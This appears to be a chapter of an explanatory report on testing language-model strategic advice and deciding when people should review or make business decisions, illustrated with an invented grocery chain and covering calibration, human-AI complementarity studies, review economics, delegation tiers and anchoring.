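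A model that gives every launch a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated in this example, since half the launches succeeded, but it is useless for choosing among them. Suppose another model gives five of the launches an 80% chance and the other five 20%, and four of the first group and one of the second succeed. It is calibrated too, and its score is 0.16 because it also separates good launches from bad ones. A Brier score reflects both qualities, so a board should ask for the frequencies behind it, such as how often events happened when the model gave them an 80% chance.

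Ten forecasts is a small sample, but it is enough here to raise suspicion. If the launches were independent and each really had an 80% chance of success, five or fewer would succeed about 3% of the time. But launches in the same year are affected by the same economy, so a bad run is more likely than that.

The invented chain has only 12 past conversions, too few to measure calibration well. It can collect more forecasts by asking the model about smaller events whose outcomes will be known within months, such as whether a refit will stay within budget or whether a rival will apply for planning permission in a given town. If events rated at 80% come true only 60% of the time, the board can correct for that overconfidence. But the model may be well calibrated on refit budgets and still be poorly calibrated on the profits of small-town discount stores.

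### Asking the same question twice

Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, examined whether language models give consistent answers about strategy. They ran two studies with 60 business models in each, one using AI-generated business models and the other using competition entries. They asked language models from five developers to compare pairs from the same industry and choose the one more likely to succeed, varying the prompt and the role the model was told to adopt, such as founder or investor.

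Research summarized in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making* found that single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased. When comparing two businesses, a consistent model picks the same one regardless of which comes first. In the first study, GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning was the most consistent, at 80.9%, while Claude 2 with a basic prompt scored 42.2%. In the second, scores ranged from 29.9% for GPT-3.5 to 78.1% for Llama 3. Choosing at random would give 50%, so a score well below that suggests that the model tends to choose whichever business comes first, or whichever comes second.

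Inconsistency can also be used to estimate a model's error rate when nobody knows the right answer. *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (Li, 2025) does this by giving the model each pair in both orders. If the model departs from its usual judgement independently in each order, with the same probability $e$, its two answers will disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$. Consistency of 80.9% then implies that $e$ is about 11%. This formula cannot explain consistency below 50%, because $2e(1-e)$ never exceeds one half. Li has a second version for models whose error rate depends on the order. Neither version can detect a model that always picks the worse business, because its answers agree perfectly.

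Order effects can also depend on how good the options are. *Fragile Preferences*, a 2025 study, found that models favoured the first résumé when comparing strong ones, but favoured later ones when the résumés were weaker. A company that tests for order effects using only its best proposals may therefore miss a different effect among its poor ones.

The 2026 models described earlier hardly ever changed their choice between written answers when the order changed, but asking the question in a different form can still produce a contradiction. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 28 pairs of gambles in 25,920 calls. The models tended to choose the safer gamble when asked to pick one, but put a higher value on the riskier one when asked for prices. The invented chain could look for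 the same contradiction by asking its model to rank two stores and then, in a separate session, to estimate how much each conversion is worth.

### What averaging removes

If single answers scatter, an obvious remedy is to ask many times and take the average. How well this works depends on how much the errors have in common. Suppose $n$ answers each have an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

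$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

As the number of answers $n$ grows, the part that differs from answer to answer shrinks, but the part they share, $\sigma^2 r$, stays the same.

If a forecast of sales growth typically misses by 4 percentage points, the variance of its error is 16. When the errors are unrelated, averaging ten such forecasts cuts the variance to 1.6 and the typical miss to about 1.3 points. When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten forecasts cuts the variance only to 8.8, which is a typical miss of about 3 points. The average of a thousand forecasts would still typically miss by about 2.8 points.

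The formula doesn't account for bias. If every forecast is 5 points too high, their average will be too. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) reports an example from the payments industry, in which five language models scored assessments of merchant risk. When the models knew which model had written each assessment, their scores averaged 0.46 points above the consensus of 26 industry experts, and scores were above the consensus in 23 of the 25 pairings of judge and author. Averaging the five models' scores would not remove this leniency. For the same reason, if all the language models on a panel favour differentiation, a vote among them will favour it too.

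In the research by Doshi and colleagues, averaging evaluations across AI models, roles and prompts brought the rankings close to those of human experts. The Harvard Business School AI Institute puts the correlation at about 0.67 in both studies, though on rank order alone it was 0.46 in the first and 0.72 in the second. The combined evaluation matched the experts' top choice in five of ten industries in the first study and four of ten in the second. With about six business models per industry, random picks would match in fewer than two.

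Running more evaluations improved agreement with the experts more than using a wider variety of models, roles and prompts. The formula suggests that this advantage runs out, because once $n$ is large, the variance can fall further only if the answers' errors are less correlated. But all these figures measure closeness to the opinion of experts, who may share a bias.

### Three kinds of test

Researchers have tested AI models' strategic advice by comparing it with investors' opinions, trying it in business simulations, and checking it against real outcomes that nobody knew at the time. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) had GPT-3.5 score business plans that investors had already judged. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes an experiment in which people and AI models made a chief executive's decisions in a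 simulated car industry. Allen and McDonald had models run a simulated battery company. The preprint *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports a forecasting tournament on live Kickstarter crowdfunding projects.

| Test | What the AI did | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with investors: Csaszar and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-3.5 scored 138 business plans | 137 investor judges, three to five per plan | Correlation of 0.52 with the judges' scores |
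| Simulation: Cambridge Judge Business School | Models made decisions for a car company | 344 participants | AI ahead on profitability and market share, but weak when unpredictable shocks hit |
| Simulation: Allen and McDonald | 34 models ran a battery company for up to eight simulated years | First attempts by 249 MBA students | Several models from early 2025 beat the student average; GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below it |
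| Real outcomes: Csaszar and colleagues, 2026 | 19 models ranked 30 ventures, with 870 pairwise comparisons each | 346 managers and three MBA-trained investors | Best model's correlation with funds raised was 0.74; humans' ranged from 0.04 to 0.45 |

### Agreement with investors

In the investor study, GPT-3.5 used the judges' scoring sheet, which had ten criteria, including the team, the finances and the market opportunity. The researchers averaged the model's scores over three runs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they report agreement of 0.51 between the model's scores and the judges' average, but only 0.25 between individual judges.

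This comparison favors the model over a human judge, because the model was compared with a panel's average scores, and averaging removes much of the scatter between members. If single judges agree at 0.25, the standard formula for averaged ratings implies that two panels of four would agree at about 0.57. So GPT-3.5 agreed with the panel slightly less than a second panel probably would have. That is still a good result for a model from 2022, at very little cost.

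The agreement also varied by criterion. It was strongest on finances and weakest on how innovative the plan was, which may be what a board considering an unusual strategy most wants to know.

Human opinion can be an unreliable standard for testing a model. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, collected about 3,000 expert scores for 300 product ideas. The experts often disagreed, and the researchers conclude that pooled scores can be a "fragile target" for a model. The investor study did not track which ventures succeeded, so it cannot show whether the judges or GPT-3.5 were right.

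### Simulations

A simulation can test a model on a series of decisions in which early choices limit later ones, and everyone can see the results. The Cambridge experiment simulated a car industry using real data on prices, sales and events such as the Covid-19 disruption. One of the experiment's authors founded the firm that designed the game, so an independent test would be welcome.

In Back Bay Battery, the player runs a company that earns about 80% of its revenue from an established battery and 20% from a new technology. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a small research budget. Sales of the established battery fall around the fourth year, and the new technology needs several years of steady funding before it pays off. The player can be fired for large losses or badly wrong sales forecasts. Allen and McDonald gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue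 and final-year revenue from the new technology.

OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5 earned good profits from the old battery but neglected the new one. The comparison with students is loose because they played in their own time and were taking a course on innovation, so they probably expected a new technology to matter.

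A more serious problem with the score is that the designers wrote the simulation so that the new battery succeeds, to teach a lesson about companies that ignore disruptive technology. A model that refuses to fund an unproven product loses here, although the same caution would save money in markets where the product never works. The result shows that these models handled one kind of transition badly. A fair test of their judgement would also include simulations in which the new technology fails.

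### Outcomes nobody knew

The Kickstarter tournament comes closest to the test a board would want. The researchers took 30 American technology projects that had launched after every model's training ended and were still raising money. GPT-5 wrote a summary of about 500 words for each project, leaving out the project's name and the money raised so far. Each model then made 870 comparisons, judging all 435 pairs of projects in both orders and predicting which project would raise more. The researchers deposited the predictions in a public archive before the campaigns closed.

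Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had the highest correlation with the funds raised, at 0.74, and put 79% of pairs in the right order. Most GPT-5 models had correlations between 0.67 and 0.71. The managers, who made the same comparisons three at a time, produced a joint ranking with a correlation of 0.19. The three investors each ranked all 30 projects, with correlations from 0.04 to 0.45. The best investor ordered 67% of pairs correctly according to the detailed results, although the paper gives a figure of roughly 60% elsewhere.

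With 30 projects, the gap between Gemini and the best investor just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.063$), while the gap between Gemini and the managers clearly meets it ($p = 0.001$). In a second round with 26 new projects and no human forecasters, correlations were somewhat lower, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models remained among the strongest.

The choice of objective changes the human results considerably. The managers' top five picks captured 85% of the money raised by the actual top five projects, while the best investor's captured only 50%. The results change because two projects raised far more than the rest, about $482,000 and $429,000. Together they account for 78% of the top five's total, so this measure depends almost entirely on picking those two. That would matter to an investor who can back five ventures. The invented chain would learn more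 from the whole ranking, because its stores differ far less.

Neither averaging rankings nor adding human rankings did much to improve on the best models. A combination of the top three models scored about 0.69, below Gemini alone. Each model's ranking already drew on 58 comparisons per project, which had removed much of the scatter, and the stronger GPT-5 variants produced very similar rankings. When rankings have a correlation of 0.9, averaging ten of them cuts the variance by only 9%. Adding a weaker forecaster can also make a good ranking less accurate.

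The tournament still differs from most strategic decisions. Campaigns close within weeks, the sum raised is only a proxy for whether a venture succeeds, and the forecasters did not help carry out the plans. The models also had to choose one project from each pair without stating a probability, so the results don't show how well calibrated they are.

### Why Gemini 2.5 Pro won one test and did badly in another

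GPT-5 shows the same split as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the tasks probably explain it. One difference is that the tournament's prompt named the result to predict, while the simulation's prompt made a general request for strategic decisions. In the simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 protected profit. A board that wanted only profit would have given both models a far higher score than Allen and McDonald's combined one.

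Allen and McDonald tested how much the vague goal had affected the results by telling the models to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5 improved a little but still did worse than the lighter models had under the original prompt. With the new instruction, o3-mini did much worse because it spent too much on the new battery and lost the job early. The vague goal therefore explains only part of the weak results.

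Mistakes also have different consequences in the two tasks. A wrong answer in the tournament affects one comparison out of 870. In the simulation, a model that postpones research in the first three years has nothing ready when the old battery declines, and it cannot make up the lost time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations included a plan to spend nothing on the new technology and save the money for the core business, which may be sensible for one year but ruinous if repeated for eight.

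Early dismissal made the scores worse, but it was not the main cause. Allen and McDonald ran an easier mode without dismissal, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's generation of models mostly showed the same preference for profit over growth. (GPT-5.2, which they tested in December 2025, came first in that mode.)

No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. A model that is good at predicting which of two stores will do better may be poor at planning four waves of conversions, so the invented chain should test the model on the job the model will do.

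### Testing the version in use

Newer models have since replaced those used in all of these tests. Someone choosing a model in late 2026 should look for results on that model and not assume that a newer one is better at strategy. In Allen and McDonald's results, models that scored higher on a hard science test also did better up to a point, but those with the best science scores did worse. In the tournament, a benchmark of expert-level reasoning explained about a third of the variation between models, while one of broad academic knowledge explained almost none. The tournament included only 19 models, so even the stronger link is tentative.

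Allen and McDonald used dated versions of models where developers offered them, because consumer chat services can change models without notice. A company should also use dated versions and repeat its tests whenever the version or prompt changes.

The invented chain could run its own small tournament. Its analysts would find 20 store conversions that other retailers have just announced, remove the names and have the model compare every pair in both orders, making 380 comparisons. They would record the model's ranking and compare it with the stores' results a year later. With 20 stores, a correlation below about 0.38 between the ranking and the results could easily be luck. If half the stores are in small towns, the analysts could also score those separately, but with ten stores they would detect only a large failure.

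## Deciding which choices a person should review or make

The case for having people review AI advice rests on four arguments. People may have information that the model lacks, new situations may fall outside its training data, someone has to set the objectives, and someone has to answer for the result. The first two are claims about accuracy, so experiments can test them. Someone would still have to set objectives and take responsibility even if the model always forecast better than the board.

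### What one review is worth

A reviewer can stop bad advice but can also block good advice. The average value of reviewing one recommendation is

$$V = p\,d\,L - (1-p)\,f\,G - c$$

Here $p$ is the share of recommendations that are wrong. The detection rate $d$ is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and $L$ is the loss they avoid each time. The false override rate $f$ is the share of sound recommendations that reviewers override, and $G$ is the gain the company misses each time. The cost of the review is $c$.

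Suppose the invented grocery chain uses AI to recommend property deals. A bad deal loses $10 million and a good one gains $4 million. Reviewers override half of the wrong recommendations and a tenth of the sound ones, and each review costs $100,000. If 20% of the recommendations are wrong, each review avoids an average of $1 million in losses and misses $320,000 in gains, for a net value of $580,000 after the cost of the review. If only 5% are wrong, the avoided losses fall to $250,000 and the missed gains rise to $380,000, so each review loses an average of $230,000.

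Setting $V$ to zero gives the break-even point:

$$p^* = \frac{fG + c}{dL + fG} = \frac{0.5}{5.4} \approx 9.3\%$$

The reviewers are equally good in both cases, and only the model has changed. A review that used to pay for itself may therefore stop doing so after a company improves its model.

At the other extreme, a model can be so bad that reviewing its advice is a waste of effort. If the chain ignored the model and made none of the deals, it would avoid every loss, miss every gain and save the cost of review. The table compares both policies with accepting every recommendation, in millions of dollars per recommendation:

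| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Review each one | Reject them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.23 | −3.30 |
| 20% | +0.58 | −1.20 |
| 50% | +2.20 | +3.00 |

With these figures, reviewing each recommendation is best when about 9% to 41% of them are wrong. Above that range, the chain should stop using the model.

The result also depends on how often reviewers reject sound advice. In a debate also titled *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the management scholar Karim Lakhani cites a study of experienced dentists in Germany, who missed about 49% of cavities and had a false-positive rate of about 31%. Reviewers with the same error rates would have $d = 0.51$ and $f = 0.31$. Even if 20% of recommendations were wrong, each of their reviews would lose about $72,000.

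The formula assumes that every recommendation is either right or wrong, with losses and gains of a fixed size. It also assumes that an override avoids the whole loss, although a board that rejects a bad plan may choose a worse one. It holds $d$ and $f$ constant, but reviewers who rarely meet an error may stop looking for one. It counts only average financial outcomes, so a company that one bad deal could bankrupt should give more weight to $L$. It also leaves out the possibility that people prepare advice more carefully when they expect someone to check it. To use the formula, a company has to estimate $d$ and $f$ for its own reviewers, for instance by testing them with seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed in recommendations.

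### Experiments on people working with AI advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people and AI did alone and together. On average, the experiments did not show complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

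In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a board does when it approves a plan. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone.

One set of experiments in the review shows how this happens. The AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks, and the interface was the same. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so for every 100 reviews they wrongly overruled the AI four more times than they corrected it. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. To raise accuracy from the AI's 73% to 90%, they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors per 100 birds,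 a detection rate of at least 63%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

The better of the two is a demanding benchmark, because the researchers identify it after seeing both results, while a company has to choose beforehand. Most of the experiments also involved choosing from a fixed set of options, as in classifying images. The combinations fell short by 0.27 on these decision tasks. They did better by 0.19 on tasks where people created something, such as a text, but this gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

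Better AI does not seem to have removed the problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI systems, points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23, which might have been a sign of improvement. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their meta-analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely new studies. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they report that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. Leaving out the experiments with unusual results shrinks that gap to 0.20. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers' own final checks covered only 30 papers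 at each stage, so the estimates may contain undetected errors.

A more hopeful reading of the 2024 result is that most experiments gave people no chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind that result and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants were given the correct answers. With this feedback, the combinations did slightly better than the better partner alone (by 0.12), and without it slightly worse (by 0.17), though neither figure clearly differs from zero. When the AI also explained its advice, the combinations did better by 0.30 with feedback and worse by 0.31 without it. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. If feedback does make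 the combination work, boards are at a disadvantage because they may wait years to learn whether an override was right.

The Kickstarter tournament, in which people and models ranked live crowdfunding projects, comes closer to strategy. Csaszar and colleagues combined the best investor's ranking with that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model. The combined ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the money raised, compared with 0.74 for Gemini alone. Pairing Gemini with another strong model, GPT-5 Mini, gave 0.77, but an improvement that small could easily be due to chance. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a person's final check on a much better model only adds noise.

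However, no investor in the tournament saw Gemini's ranking or chose where to depart from it, because the researchers combined the rankings afterwards. A reviewer who changed only one or two of Gemini's picks might have done less damage, or even improved the result. People and models also worked from the same short summaries, so the investors could not draw on inside knowledge of a venture. Csaszar and colleagues add that the trap may not appear where people have richer information, or where the outcome depends on what the evaluators do next. Both conditions apply to the invented chain, whose managers know the stores and will run them after conversion.

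### Information the model lacks

A second source of information can add a great deal if it is independent of the first. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it. If both flag it, and they relied on different evidence, the chance is 83.1%.

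If the doctor and the AI relied on the same X-ray, the second flag adds far less. People tend to overlook this and treat sources that share evidence as independent, an error called correlation neglect. In the invented chain, the finance director has read the same sales reports that the model was trained on. If she thinks a store looks promising and the model also rates it highly, she may take this as confirmation, even though both judgments rest on the same good quarter.

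Amin and colleagues work out when this mistake cancels the benefit of advice. In their model, the world contains many small clues about an outcome, and the person and the AI each see some of them. The overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A perfectly rational person would count each shared clue once, and the AI's advice could never make that person's decisions worse on average. A person with correlation neglect counts the shared clues twice, and their expected squared error is

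$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T}\right)$$

Each $\tau$ is a precision, which is higher when the information is more exact. $\tau_H$ describes the person's information, $\tau_A$ the AI's, and $\tau_0$ what anyone would assume before seeing either. $T$ is the sum of the three. The factor $1/T$ is the error the person would make if the two sources were independent, and the bracket raises it to account for the overlap.

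Suppose all three precisions equal 1. The person and the AI each have an error of 0.50 alone. With an overlap of 0.2, the person with the AI's advice has an error of 0.38, much better than either alone. If the overlap rises to 0.8, the error is 0.51, slightly worse than either alone. A rational person with the same overlap would have had an error of 0.47, so the advice contained useful information, but double counting more than cancelled its benefit.

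Complementarity becomes impossible once the overlap exceeds

$$\bar{\lambda} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\tau_H}{2(\tau_0 + \tau_H)}$$

which is 0.75 in this example. When the overlap is between 0.5 and this limit, advice from a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, advice from a stronger one improves them, and a stronger AI still does best with no person involved. When the overlap is below 0.5, the AI's advice always helps the person, though a strong enough AI will again do better by itself unless there is no overlap at all.

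Amin and colleagues conclude that automation will eventually outperform people working with AI if the AI keeps improving and people's use of it does not. The conclusion assumes, among other things, that the overlap between what people and the AI know stays about the same as models improve. They argue that it will if the AI keeps drawing on the same pool of sources. Their work is theoretical, and they leave measuring the overlap in real settings to future research. On their account, how much a director knows about the business matters less to a board than how much of that knowledge the model lacks.

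The relationship between a person's errors and the AI's also matters. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that when the two are negatively correlated, so that the person and the AI tend to miss in opposite directions, the person can combine their judgements in a way that guarantees an improvement. This condition is hard to meet. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked for cases in which people could correct an AI and found that the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items. Simply combining the two sets of judgements raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. The tasks were not strategic decisions, but the results suggest that reviewers can correct few errors when the model is good and they have only the information it has.

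Private information is usually more useful before the recommendation than after it. If the property director knows that a rival has bought land near one candidate store, she can veto that store at the board meeting, but telling the analysts earlier would let them check for land purchases near all 40 candidates. Some information can't go into a data file, such as confidential merger talks or a regional manager's plan to resign, and this gives a reviewer good grounds for an override. Experienced managers may also know more than they can put into words. But a reviewer who can't name anything the model lacks may only be rereading the same evidence.

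### Situations that past data do not cover

In the debate mentioned above, the strategy scholar Teppo Felin argues that AI cannot do strategy at all, because it learns from the past while strategy depends on theories about the future. He and Matthias Holweg imagine a language model trained in 1633 on all the scientific text then available. If someone asked it about Galileo, it would output that the Earth does not circle the Sun, because that was the view in nearly all the texts. Felin adds that researchers at the University of Zurich have since trained models only on text from before dates such as 1913, and that these models reproduce the dominant beliefs of their time.

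A study by Bonelli found that venture capitalists who adopted machine-learning tools favoured start-ups that resembled past successes, and less often backed the unusual ones that became rare major successes. Another study, by Gius, found that disagreement among a start-up's judges was the best predictor of its success. If that holds generally, averaging opinions discards useful information.

The thought experiment shows that a model can be wrong about a new idea, but most learned people in 1633 would have given the same answer. To justify human review, the argument also has to show that the reviewer would recognise the next Galileo, and would not give the same support to the many people with new theories that are wrong. Felipe Csaszar replies in the debate that people, too, learn only from past experience, and that AI could find new options by searching through far more combinations than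 a human team can. Lakhani adds that the Wright brothers built on 30 years of earlier work on flight. (Felin's answer is that a search needs some theory of which combinations are worth trying.)

The Kickstarter projects were also new to the models, which still ranked them better than the people did. This is evidence against the claim that models are useless for predicting the future. But a crowdfunding campaign is a familiar kind of event even when the product is new, and Csaszar and colleagues accept that a new business model in an emerging industry may be harder to judge.

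People also don't reliably notice when a task is beyond a model's abilities. Lakhani describes a field experiment with Boston Consulting Group in which using GPT-4 improved consultants' performance by 40% on tasks within the model's abilities and reduced it by 20% on tasks outside them, where a reviewer is supposed to be most useful.

In the formula, novelty raises $p$, the share of advice that is wrong, but does not raise $d$. The invented chain's model may well be wrong about many of the 24 small-town candidates. The directors have never converted a small-town store either, so they may be no better at identifying which ones. The two-store trial suggested earlier would give both the model and the directors results to learn from.

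### Choosing the objective

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who also took part in the debate, argues that strategy involves refining goals as well as finding ways to reach them, so people have to stay involved enough to check that the output reflects what they want. This is hard to dispute, since the invented chain's board could not learn from any amount of sales data whether to prefer profit or keeping a rival out of town.

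Most of this work belongs before the model runs, when people choose what it should predict and which plans are unacceptable. A board that has done this well has less to decide at the approval stage, but it will still have some decisions to make, because people often discover what they want by looking at the options. For example, directors who asked for the most profitable plan may see that it would remove the fresh food counter from the only shop within 20 miles of a town, and decide that they are not willing to do this even if every forecast is exact.

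When a board overrides a forecast to change the objective rather than correct an error, it should record that reason. Otherwise, analysts who later find that the forecast was sound will count the override as a mistake.

### Answering for the result

People can be held accountable for a decision in ways that software cannot, which is a reason to keep a person in charge even when the software's forecasts are accurate. Employees who lose their jobs in a store closure can reasonably expect an explanation from someone with the power to decide otherwise. Shareholders can remove a director, voters can remove a minister, and directors have legal duties when they approve a plan.

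The formula doesn't include these reasons, but it gives the cost of keeping reviewers because of them. In the property example, when only 5% of recommendations are wrong, keeping reviewers costs the chain $230,000 per recommendation. The chain might think this a fair price for having someone who will answer for each deal, but it gets nothing for the money if the reviewer approves every recommendation without checking it.

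The clearest public commitment to human control concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use them. The United States had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment the same year.

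None of these promises makes an exception for a machine that proves more accurate than people. Supporters of human control sometimes argue from accuracy, often citing Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. But one case can't show how often people would catch such errors. The commitment to human control makes sense even without the accuracy argument, because nobody can reverse a nuclear strike and few people would accept a machine's authority to start a war on their behalf.

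The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision. Software could still produce the warning and the list of options that a president sees, perhaps with minutes left to choose. The American promise of 2022 also covers the actions that inform the decision.

### The delegation ladder

Between having a person make every choice and leaving everything to software, there are several intermediate arrangements. In the essay *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Csaszar, Lee, Zemsky and Zenger arrange them on a "delegation ladder" with four tiers, each of which they compare to a job:

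1. **Informational support (analyst).** The AI gathers and summarises information, and people make all the decisions.
2. **Tactical recommender (associate).** The AI proposes options within limits that people have set.
3. **Bounded operator (unit manager).** The AI makes recurring decisions itself, under explicit rules and budgets.
4. **Strategic executive (chief executive).** The AI proposes or makes major commitments, such as a merger or entry into a new market.

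An AI system moves up the ladder as the organisation becomes able to score its decisions, contain its errors, state the objective and assign responsibility, the four conditions described earlier. The essay compares this to financial trading, where algorithms had a verified record of better results and competition quickly pushed firms to let them decide. By the same logic, an AI that reasons very well about new markets may remain a recommender for years because nobody can check whether it is right.

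In the invented chain, the model that ranks the 40 candidate stores is in the second tier. The third tier includes software that moves advertising money between the converted stores within a monthly budget. If the board let the software approve conversions, the software would be in the fourth tier.

The ladder is based on argument and analogy, not on data from companies. It is mainly a prediction about when organisations will delegate, which may not be when they should. Competition could push a firm up the ladder before it has any way of checking the results. An AI's official tier may also differ from its real one. If a board approves every proposal the AI makes, an AI classed as a recommender in effect has the authority of a chief executive.

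Csaszar expects AI to become capable of strategy, yet still recommends human oversight where the stakes are high and feedback is weak. This is a sensible precaution, but weak feedback also makes it very hard to show that the overseers are helping.

### A rule for sorting decisions

Four properties of a decision help to settle what a person should do about it: how easily the organisation can reverse it, how new the situation is, whether the reviewer has information that the model lacks, and who must answer for the result. They lead to the following rule:

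- If the organisation can undo a mistake quickly and cheaply, the system can act within set limits while a person watches. The exception is a choice that someone must answer for personally, for instance because it affects a person's safety or livelihood.
- If a mistake is hard to undo, a named person or group must approve the choice before it takes effect.
- If, in addition, the situation is unlike the cases on which the organisation has tested the model, or the choice depends on what the organisation wants, people should make the decision themselves and treat the AI's output as background. Where they can, they should run a small trial first.
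- If the model has passed tests on similar cases, the reviewers should follow it unless they can name relevant information that it lacks or a fault in how it reached its advice.

Applied to the invented chain, the rule gives these results:

| Decision | Easy to reverse? | Similar to tested cases? | What people may know that the model doesn't | Who answers for it | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
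| Daily milk orders | Yes, by the next day | Yes | A local event | Supply manager | System acts, with a person on the loop |
| Moving advertising money between converted stores | Yes, within weeks | Partly | A rival's promotion | Regional manager | System acts within a budget, with a person on the loop |
| Converting the 16 candidates outside small towns | No | Yes, but only 12 cases | Rivals' land purchases | Board | Board approves, and overrides only for a stated reason |
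| Converting the 24 small-town candidates | No | No | Very little | Board | Board decides after a two-store trial |
| Entering the discount market at all | No | No | The board's own aims | Board | Board decides, and AI supplies information and options |

The rule is a judgement based on incomplete evidence, and it needs adjusting where that evidence is thin. For example, twelve earlier conversions are a weak test of the model, so the board should be more willing to question its advice on the 16 candidates than it would be after 200 conversions. A company can also change a decision's place in the table, for instance by converting the stores in four waves. Each conversion is still as hard to reverse, but the board can cancel the later waves if the first one goes badly.

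## Presenting AI options without steering the decision-maker

The invented grocery chain's directors are supposed to override the model's ranking of the 16 candidate stores only if they can name information the model lacks or a fault in how it reached its advice. They will normally look for these after reading the board paper, which opens with the 9% sales forecast. By then the forecast has probably moved their own estimates towards it, so their check on the advice is not independent of it.

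### How advice moves a judgement

Psychologists measure the pull of advice by comparing a person's estimates before and after seeing it. If someone first estimates $j_0$, then sees the advice $a$ and settles on $j_1$, the weight they gave the advice is

$$w = \frac{j_1 - j_0}{a - j_0}$$

A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it outright. Suppose the chain's finance director expects sales to rise 3%, reads the model's forecast of 9%, and settles on 7.5%. She moved 4.5 points across a 6-point gap, so her weight is 4.5 divided by 6, or 0.75.

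Whether that is too much depends on how accurate she and the model are. If neither is biased and their errors are unrelated, the weight with the smallest expected squared error is

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_H^2}{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_A^2}$$

where $\sigma_H^2$ is the variance of her errors and $\sigma_A^2$ the variance of the model's. If her forecasts typically miss by 6 percentage points and the model's by 4, the best weight is 36/52, or about 0.69, so she is close. Now suppose that in small towns, where the model has no comparable cases, it typically misses by 12 points. The best weight there is only 0.2. A director who knows this and still gives the forecast a weight of 0.75 is showing automation bias.

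Automation bias also includes missing what the system does not flag, which can't be measured by how much weight people give its advice. A director who would normally ask about rivals' plans may not think to ask when the board paper has a neat section on risks that leaves rivals out.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice because an algorithm gave it, often after seeing the algorithm err. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which people abandoned algorithms after seeing even minor mistakes and relied on worse human judgement instead. The aversion shrank substantially when people could adjust the algorithm's output, even slightly.

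Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number or option they saw first. In the best-known demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, although the wheel was obviously irrelevant to the question.

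Anchoring makes it hard to see how much weight advice received. If the finance director reads the paper before forming a view, she may sincerely report 6% as her independent estimate, when she would have said 3% without it. A board that averages her 6% with the model's 9% gets 7.5%. The board appears to have weighted the two equally, but the model's weight is again 0.75. The board can't detect this because no one recorded the 3%.

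An option can act as an anchor too. If the paper opens with a plan to convert 40 stores, directors may argue about whether 35 would be safer and never ask whether the chain should convert any. (The order of options can also sway the language model that drafts the paper, as described earlier.)

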